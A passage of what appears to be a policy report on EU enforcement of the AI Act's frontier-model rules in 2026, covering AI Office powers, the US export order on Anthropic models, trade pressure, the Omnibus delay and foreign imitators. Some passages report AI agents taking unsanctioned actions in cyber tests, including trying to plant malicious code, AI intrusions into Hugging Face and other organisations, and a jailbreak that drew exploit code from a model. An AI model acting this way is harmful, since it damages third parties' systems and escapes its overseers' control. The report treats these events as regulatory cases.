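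The office can draw on outside experts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting before enforcement began, and that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The panel includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Virkkunen called a meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

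Besides giving advice, the panel can have the Commission demand information from a provider on its behalf by submitting a reasoned request. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, without the open call it must normally hold for outside experts. The panel's sixty members are useful for occasional tests, but as outside experts they cannot take over the office's daily supervision.

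Getting into the models has been another obstacle. The Next Web reported in the summer that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to obtain access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since then the office's legal position has improved. The implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, spells out what the Commission can demand for an evaluation:

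- the model's weights and source code, and the infrastructure that hosts the model
- every level of access that the company gives to its own employees
- an end to any logging that would let the company track what the evaluators do.

The Commission still needs somewhere to run such tests, and etailment reports that it is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it. Running these tests safely is difficult. Wright describes cyber tests between 25 and 28 July at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models for years, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute's staff noticed the traffic leaving their network and contained it within about an hour. Without staff who can do that, a new European facility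 could cause similar incidents.

Until the Commission can run its own tests, it depends largely on what providers declare. A developer adds up its own computing power, chooses its own acceptable level of risk and decides whether an incident is serious. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that almost everything the public knows about the case came from the company responsible, although Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently. A victim like Hugging Face gives a regulator a second account to compare with the developer's, but most failures inside a laboratory have no outside victim.

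Complaints could give the AI Office some independent information, but two of its three complaint channels require complainants to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A small company whose whole product depends on a developer's model may hesitate to sign a complaint about that developer. Employees who use the whistleblower tool are probably the better source, since they can see internal test results that customers can't.

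### Dialogue or the full ladder

In July a group of think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts published an open letter urging the AI Office to use its powers actively and as soon as concerns arise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued at the time that companies should prevent harm, not just correct it afterwards.

A second open letter went to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government, in November. Uuk's newsletter lists its organisers as Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, joined them. They want the Commission to follow its requests with its other enforcement powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their other main demand is that the EU build the capacity to verify providers' declarations,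 such as the computing power they used and their models' evaluation scores.

The Commission responds that it enforces in stages. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations may follow. On LinkedIn she wrote that the Commission was ready to do whatever was needed to make companies comply. The Commission's tone hardened in September, when a spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, but it did not change its method.

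There is a reasonable case for that order. The developers alone hold most of the information the office needs, and a company that expects a fine will have its lawyers review every answer. Mätzler, who saw the period before August from the companies' side, calls the office's approach then very cooperative, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the office about their incidents during those months. If the EU courts annulled a fine for weak evidence, it would also do lasting harm to a new regulator, particularly since US threats over EU fines make every such case political.

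The main weakness of enforcement is that it is slow. The AI Office sent its questions about the incidents almost four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. By then OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to a newer generation. If the office needs months for each round of questions, it will usually be asking about models the company has already replaced. Delay does less harm with training summaries, because a model's training data do not change after training.

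The campaigners' best argument is for evaluations, which come before any penalty. The office can carry one out without accusing the company of anything, and it would get evidence that does not come from the company. Insufficient answers to a formal request are enough to justify an evaluation. If Euronews is right that the Commission already found the voluntary information insufficient, the formal replies may well fall short too. The office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and the board next meets in early March 2027, according to Uuk, though the office could presumably consult it in writing sooner.

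The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. No such order is on record. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because Article 101 lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for its proceedings, and a ban on selling a model arguably goes beyond procedure.

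### Four months compared with older laws

Enforcement of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also began slowly against large companies. The law started to apply in May 2018, and campaign groups filed complaints against Google within days. After four months, no regulator had used it to fine a large technology company. France's data-protection authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, about eight months after the law started to apply. The AI Office will reach the eight-month point in early April 2027.

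Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate of 91 GDPR fines in the law's first year. The GDPR is largely decentralised, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes, and those fines came from authorities in 28 countries. That is about three per country, or one every four months. If fines came at random at that rate, a single country would have none in about a third of all four-month periods. By this measure, we can infer very little about the AI Office from four months without a fine.

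The AI Office is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is new, whereas national data-protection authorities had existed for decades and had experienced staff. But those authorities had to watch millions of organisations, while the office supervises only a few dozen providers and already knows which ones matter most.

A closer precedent is the Digital Services Act, because the Commission itself enforces that law against the largest online platforms, whose duties began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December, just under four months later. The AI Office has passed the same point without announcing any proceedings. Christoph thinks the early cases made platforms take the law more seriously even though none led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, also against X, came only in December 2025. The Commission had a larger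 staff for that work and years of experience in competition cases, so the AI Office is only slightly behind a better-equipped team.

The speed of early GDPR enforcement was a poor guide to how the law would work. Regulators in many countries issued fines in the first year, but serious delays appeared later, in the large cross-border cases that the Irish regulator handled. The AI Office has no equivalent of the small cases that made up much of the GDPR's early activity. Nearly every case it opens will be against a large company with good lawyers, the kind of case in which GDPR enforcement was slowest.

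The AI Office used its first power within weeks, and the largest companies answered. The office then asked more specific questions when the first answers did not give it a full picture. A developer that expected the Act to be ignored after August has reason to reconsider.

No one knows yet whether the Commission would take a popular model off the European market. That possibility accounted for most of the deterrent in the earlier calculation of what a developer stands to lose, and the office has done nothing yet that would help a company estimate how likely it is. Developers would learn more about this from a first evaluation than from a small fine for a missing document.

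Four months of enforcement also cannot show whether risk has fallen. The intrusions at Hugging Face and the three other organisations took place before the Commission could fine anyone, so they are not evidence that enforcement failed. The replies to the November questions should give the AI Office its first rough count of such incidents. A higher count next year could mean that models are escaping more often or that companies have become better at detecting escapes.

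## Case studies of outside pressure on the EU: the US export order, trade threats and the 2026 amendment

The EU enforces its frontier rules against companies whose home government can block Europe's access to their models and raise tariffs on European goods. In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Anthropic's two newest models for almost three weeks because of a US order, and that summer President Trump threatened the EU over a fine on Google. In July an amendment postponed much of the AI Act. Politicians announce pressure, so it is easy to document, but its effects are harder to establish because that requires some idea of what the EU would have done without it.

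### The wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most people. It released the model only to selected organisations, most of them American, so they could fix their software first. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and that agency had not tested the model. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it and published an assessment.

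By 11 May Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, as Schaefer reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office. Observers offered two explanations for the difference:

- US officials stood in the way. They opposed wider access on security grounds, and Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, which relays a CNBC report.
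- Anthropic wanted only a few proven testers. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that the company might be trying to limit leaks and bureaucracy, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" beside the British institute.

The British institute tested Mythos in April, which it could hardly have done if Washington had opposed all foreign access from the start. That favours Law's explanation for the early months. But by September the British institute had not received the newest version, Mythos 5.1, either, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic's choice of testers probably mattered most in the spring, and US permission mattered more as the models improved.

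The Commission was also waiting for its enforcement powers, which would begin in August. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that it would then ensure access "if needed", as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May, and the company offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The EU first had to set up a secure arrangement for using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

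### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the company received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

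The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them.

Access came back in stages, and Europeans who wanted Mythos waited longest:

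- 26 June: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). These were a set of American organisations.
- 30 June: the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returned worldwide after 19 days. Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its international partners with the US government.
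- 10 September: the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. It added that the agency would not get Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the terms. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It also promised computing power for government research and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

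Anthropic applied the classifier to Fable 5 everywhere, so European programmers now get more refusals because of a dispute between the company and Washington. This is the Brussels Effect in reverse, with a US objection leading a company to change the product it sells worldwide.

#### Was Europe the target?

The order might have been a security measure, a move in a quarrel with Anthropic, or a way to gain leverage over other countries.

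Anthropic disputed the security case. It found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. The company had an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The Defense Department had also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use. But that dispute does not explain why the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first released only to government-approved partners. A general worry about models that are good at hacking fits both events better.

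Little evidence suggests that the order was a response to European regulation. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet the White House told its government there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

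#### Did ENISA lose access?

Reports disagree on whether the order cut off ENISA's working access or only an offer of access. The Next Web listed the agency among the users that lost access, and PYMNTS' *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic gave it access at the start of June. But an ENISA official told Digital Watch's source that the agency had no active access at that point, and ENISA sources told Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the offer was still unconfirmed. In September, Bloomberg reported that an offer in late May was followed by months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. Most likely the order froze an offer that ENISA had not yet been able to use.

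The Commission protested mildly. Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen raised the ban with both the Trump administration and Anthropic.

### What Brussels and Washington can each compel

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model for an evaluation and fine a company that refuses. Each demand must give reasons and a deadline, according to Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations*.

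The US directive took effect immediately and gave no detailed reasons, and Anthropic complied the same evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The EU's procedure is closer to such a process but much slower.

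The Commission can examine a model or remove it from sale, but it can't make a company supply one. Removal is its heaviest sanction, and it was no use against a US order that had already cut off Europeans' access. Article 92 would not have helped Europe's banks and hospitals either, because it provides access only for evaluating a model, and they needed to use one to repair their software. Restoring their access depended on reaching an agreement.

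Whether the Act covered Mythos was also in doubt. In April the law firm CMS thought that the EU might have no authority over a model Anthropic did not offer there, and that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for testing before release (CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*). The position changed in July. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which is on sale in Europe, and the Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. By that reasoning, the AI Office has been able to demand Mythos 5 since 2 August, though no court has considered the point.

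If the export controls had still been in force in August, such a demand would have forced Anthropic to either risk a fine from the EU or break US law. Chinese developers may face the same choice under their Data Security Law. Few companies would defy their own government's national-security order to avoid a European fine.

ENISA got access 39 days after the Commission's powers began. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents this as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act working as intended. The timing fits, but the Commission has not said that it used Article 92, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September, but received Mythos five months after it was announced. Both companies faced the same law, so the difference must come from the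 companies' willingness, Washington's attitude to each model, or the EU's readiness to receive it.

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received for testing. Testing a version with more safeguards would reveal less about what an attacker could do.

### Trade threats

American objections to European technology law began well before the export order. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. That April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. In a joint trade statement that August, the US and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

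The threats usually followed a penalty. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation. After it fined X that December, the US government barred the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the country. In the summer of 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google for breaching the Digital Markets Act. Three days before the AI Office's powers began, Soares reported that Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said that it would pay "a very big price".

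There is little public evidence that this pressure changed how the EU enforces the AI Act. The Commission published the Code three months after the American letter, began enforcing the frontier rules on the planned date, and directed its second round of questions at two American companies. It also asked for more staff, which it would have had little reason to do if it planned to give way. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission wanted 38 more for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

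But if pressure worked, it would mostly have kept the EU from acting. A new regulator that has fined nobody in four months could be either cautious or intimidated. The Code may also be softer than it would have been without the American letter, although the companies were lobbying for similar changes at the time, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate.

The one direct allegation that the EU retreated concerns a different law, its June package on cloud computing and chips. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and argued that the Commission had weakened its rules on buying European under pressure from Washington, as Nolan reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Caffarra leads an industry group that would gain from stronger rules, and the Commission had other reasons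 for caution, such as the cost to governments of switching suppliers. Still, if her claim is right, it suggests that American pressure works best on laws that the EU is still drafting.

Comparing similar cases would give better evidence of political influence. If the AI Office pursued Mistral or a Chinese developer over a missing document but not an American company for the same fault, politics would be a likely explanation. The same would be true if the Commission dropped a case in the middle of a trade negotiation. Only requests for information are on record, so there are no similar cases to compare yet.

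Threats can also influence companies without changing any official's mind. In the earlier example with invented figures, a developer that saw a 10% chance of losing its European market expected defiance to cost €130 million, against €80 million for complying worldwide. If a trade threat convinced it that the Commission would never dare to act, or that the chance was at most 4%, the expected cost of defiance would fall to about €70 million or less, and the developer would do better to ignore the rules. The organisers of the July open letter to the Commission had a similar concern. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

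### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 as a simplification of the AI Act. The Omnibus began to apply on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's largest set of duties was due to start. The table shows the main dates, most of them from *EU AI Act News* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Mayer Brown.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
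|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety components in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
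| Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

A high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives a company that sells hiring software sixteen more months to install products that may never have to comply.

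Other changes are permanent, though none of them changes the duties of frontier developers. Makers of AI-enabled machinery will be regulated under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so that a function that only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically count as high-risk. It extends some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and lets companies process sensitive personal data where they strictly need it to correct bias.

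#### Why the EU delayed

The official reason is that the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn duties such as "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for them. The Act also required the Commission to explain by February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but its draft guidance came out only on 19 May, 75 days before the rules were due to apply. In September, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) judged that many of the issues most important to providers were still unclear.

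Unreadiness explains well which rules the EU delayed. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which depended on missing standards, but left alone the frontier rules, which had a finished Code of Practice. It doesn't explain why machinery makers got a separate regime or why larger companies got relief meant for small ones.

Pressure from European industry explains those changes better. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and on the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed the high-risk delay four months later. European manufacturers are also strong in machinery, where American AI developers have little at stake.

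The amendment left the frontier rules unchanged. Most of the companies those rules bind are American, so concessions to American pressure would probably have appeared there. The new ban also burdens American image generators as much as any others. American companies benefit from the high-risk delay, since many of them sell hiring and education software, and Washington may have influenced the mood of the European debate on competitiveness. Still, the text of the amendment points mainly to standards and European companies as the reasons for it.

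The unchanged dates may be weaker evidence that the EU resisted US pressure than they appear. The frontier duties consist mostly of procedures that the leading companies already followed, so keeping them did little to strain relations with Washington. If the EU wanted to avoid a dispute, it could keep the text and enforce it gently, and the amendment would look the same.

The amendment may also encourage developers to delay compliance, because companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money early while those that waited gained sixteen months. A developer that must bring older models into compliance by August 2027 might reasonably expect that deadline to move too.

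#### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates are older than the Act. In 2021 the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated the cost of the Commission's draft rules for high-risk systems. For a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop, they priced the working hours needed for the tasks that the law would add, such as documentation, data checks and human oversight. These came to about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the development cost. A company with no quality-management system would also pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to run it.

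The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that often criticizes technology regulation, used these figures to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. It estimated that a small company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

The CEPS researchers objected that their 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had not already adopted any of the required practices. The Commission expected between 5% and 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If the share is 10%, an extra 17% on those systems adds 1.7% to total spending on AI, and less if some companies already keep good records. The critics had a stronger case about small companies, since a quality-management system costs a firm with one product nearly as much as a firm with fifty.

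All these estimates are based on the tasks in a draft of the law, not on what companies spent, and they leave out the cost of uncertainty, such as legal advice on unfinished rules. They also predate the duties on general-purpose models, so they don't cover costs for frontier models. The Commission forecast that the wider Digital Omnibus, which also covers data and cybersecurity rules, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers companies' paperwork but not any harm to people that the delayed rules would have prevented, which was the main complaint of the civil-society groups that opposed the package.

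There is little evidence that regulation is holding European AI back. A European Central Bank survey, summarised by PYMNTS, found that 70% of firms in the euro area use AI but only 7% use it intensively. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, but intensive use is more common among smaller and newer firms. If fear of compliance costs were the main obstacle, it should hold small firms back most. However, the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so the survey can only reflect what firms expected of them.

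Europe's lag in frontier models has simpler explanations than regulation. Nolan lists energy prices and shortages of capital alongside regulation as obstacles to building data centres in Europe, and cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Relaxing the AI Act wouldn't supply chips or electricity.

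### Build models or secure access

The export order started a security debate about this weakness. European politicians who agreed on little else said that the EU could not rely on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. They disagreed about the remedy, as did the researchers whose views appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

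#### The case for European models

Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing, an "Airbus moment" named after the aircraft maker that several European governments built up together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

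The Commission had begun work on this before the order. Its Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June includes a proposed law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and any supplier could compete for the rest.

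The obstacles are large. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" in two years and that German electricity generation was back at its 1985 level. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, questioned whether Europe should try to catch up. She told Nolan that if European models trail by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not justify the cost, and smaller, more efficient models may serve Europe better. Her argument works for office software but is weaker for cyber defence, where a defender can lose because the attacker's model finds a flaw that the defender's model missed.

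The AI Office would also have more power over European developers. A developer with its staff, data centres and bank accounts in the EU could not escape the Office by leaving the EU market, and no foreign order could stop it from answering questions. But the Commission would be regulating a company it had helped to fund, and strict enforcement would hurt that investment. Mistral was among the companies that asked for a pause in the AI Act in 2025.

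#### The case for contracts and trade policy

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe that Europe could compete with the United States on models like Mythos. He proposed that Europe secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments and backed by credible threats in trade policy.

An ordinary commercial contract would not be enough to guarantee Europe access to US models. Anthropic had paying customers all over Europe on 12 June, and it cut them off because US law required it to. Servers in Frankfurt would not have helped, because the directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, probably in a trade agreement, and the US would want something in return. It has been asking for lighter enforcement of European digital law. Röttger's plan could therefore strengthen Europe's supply of models but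 weaken its regulation of them, unless the EU kept the two subjects apart in the negotiations.

Access terms could also support regulation. The US government obtained early testing of new models and help from Anthropic's staff as part of a settlement, though no statute required either. The EU could ask for the same in return for hosting data centres. Its evaluators currently have to work out the practical terms one model at a time, as ENISA did with Mythos.

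The Commission is pursuing parts of both strategies. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 7 July 2026) promises a blueprint for how European organisations can get access to advanced models, a secure testing platform that ENISA will help run, and a European capacity for evaluating models that should be working in 2027. It also repeats the Commission's aim of developing sovereign AI. The evaluation capacity matters most for the AI Act, because Schaefer's sources treated the lack of a proven European tester as a reason for Anthropic to say no. The blueprint is only guidance, so it does not bind developers or the US government.

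In the meantime the plan advises organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities with AI that is already available, including open-source models. Once a company has downloaded a model, a US export order cannot cut off its access. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on this, because commercial developers may stop publishing their weights. Open models also make the EU's own rules harder to enforce, because the Commission cannot control downloaded copies either. When Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, people could still download the model from Hugging Face, as CEPS points out.

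## Surveys of whether other countries follow the EU

The de jure Brussels Effect, in which foreign governments adopt EU-style laws, has been weak for frontier models. In the most detailed survey so far, South Korea is the only one of seventeen jurisdictions outside the EU that has written its own binding duties for companies that build general-purpose models. Brazil and Chile have drafted laws that borrow from the AI Act, but neither law has passed. Some of the similarities between foreign and EU rules may have causes other than EU influence.

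### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys "middle powers", which it defines as places that have no frontier developer and must regulate models that foreign companies build. It uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier developer, so the sample includes France even though Mistral is based there. The sample excludes the United States and China, so the survey does not cover American state laws.

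The researchers picked twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, to cover every region and to suit the languages their team could read. They also scored each country's economic, military and diplomatic weight. The scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, so the sample is varied, but it is not random and the results may not hold elsewhere.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, and documents that addressed a danger specific to such models. From the 101 documents that qualified, they extracted every provision on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, or reporting serious incidents. They noted who had to act and whether the text was binding, and they recorded when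 a complete search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

The team found 382 provisions, only 85 of them (22%) in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8. Half of the jurisdictions have none of their own, although these include France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. Many of the binding rules outside the EU do not cover the companies that build models. The UK's are all in laws on online safety and crime, and Brazil's are in criminal law and in rules for courts and elections.

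| Duty on the model's developer | Binding law in force | Elsewhere in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | EU, South Korea | Guidance, and bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Evaluate the model | EU, and arguably South Korea | Guidance, and bills in the same four countries |
| Report serious incidents | EU | Guidance, and a bill in Brazil |

South Korea's place in the second row is uncertain. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they list Article 30 of the Korean law as doing so.

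The surveys do not count how many jurisdictions borrowed from the EU. The nearest evidence is which of the AI Act's two classifications other jurisdictions have adopted. The Act classifies high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by use and general-purpose models by capability. Outside South Korea, other jurisdictions have adopted the classification by use, and none has adopted the EU's model category by name. The EU itself has postponed the high-risk part of the Act, which is the part that has spread, to December 2027.

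The British design for testing models has been more popular than the EU's. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can force a company to act on the results. The others are more like the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies choose to submit.

Legal texts may understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. But this pressure depends on an existing relationship between regulator and firm, so it works much better on a Japanese government supplier than on a California developer that sells nothing to the Japanese government. The method may also favour the EU, because the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, and a law designed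 differently would fit them less well.

A country can also have few AI rules of its own because it benefits from the EU's. An expert reviewer said Switzerland has no AI legislation because it relies on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. If a developer has assessed a model for the EU market, Swiss users of the same model benefit from that assessment. Switzerland doesn't count as an imitator, even though European law affects the models its people use.

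### What the likeliest imitators kept and dropped

CEPA's study, apparently from 2025, looked at AI laws in general and reached a similar result. It found that Peru had passed laws modeled on the EU's and that Canada and Brazil were drafting them, while the UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan preferred lighter approaches. Norway is putting the AI Act into its own law, but as a close partner in the EU's single market rather than by choosing to imitate the EU. One explanation CEPA reports comes from Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, who argues that the Act is a patchwork of product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes, which would make it hard for another country to reuse.

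#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the EU's frontier rules. Like the EU's AI Act, it combines a computing threshold with a power to designate models, and it requires companies to assess and manage risks.

South Korea's law is much softer than the EU's. To fall in its upper tier, a model must exceed 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, be state of the art, and meet a test of severity. The largest Chinese models are therefore in the EU's upper tier but not South Korea's. The Korean law names no catastrophic danger, such as help with biological weapons, and creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, although the government was consulting this summer on a notice that may partly fill that gap.

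According to CEPA, South Korea's law also leaves out the EU's outright bans and its heavy checks before launch. Its fines are capped at 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's maximum for a model provider is at least €15 million, more than 700 times as much. A frontier developer could easily pay the Korean maximum, so the law probably influences developers more through their reputation and their relations with the ministry than through fines.

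#### Brazil

Brazil's AI bill also sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and puts heavier duties on others. According to Aparecidanet's *Senado aprova regulamentação da IA* (2024), two senators said during the debate that foreign legislation had inspired the discussions. Their statements are better evidence of borrowing than a resemblance between texts.

Brazil's Senate weakened the AI bill before approving it on 10 December 2024. It took social-media algorithms off the high-risk list and made companies' preliminary risk assessments voluntary, except for generative and general-purpose systems. Folha Popular's *Senado aprova regulamentação da inteligência artificial* reported that the Senate also changed the bill to allow, rather than require, the president to create a new oversight system. Developers of large models gained little from the change on assessments, because they would still have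 to do them.

The bill goes further than the EU on copyright. Developers would have to publish a summary of the protected content they used, much as in the EU, but they would also have to pay the rightsholders.

Brazil's AI bill is not law. In May 2026 the speaker of the lower house promised a vote within the year and expected the committee's report on 9 June, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) found from the official record that on 5 November the committee was still waiting for the report. Any change by the lower house would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the bill would take effect 730 days after publication, so most of a law published in spring 2027 would not apply until 2029.

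American pressure is a possible reason for the delay, but the progress of a separate bill on competition among large platforms suggests that it isn't the main obstacle to European-style law. In July the US announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an inquiry into digital trade, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce also accused Brazil of "repeating Europe's mistakes" in the competition bill. The lower house still passed that bill on 3 December by 311 votes to 160, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules* (2026).

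#### Canada, Peru and Chile

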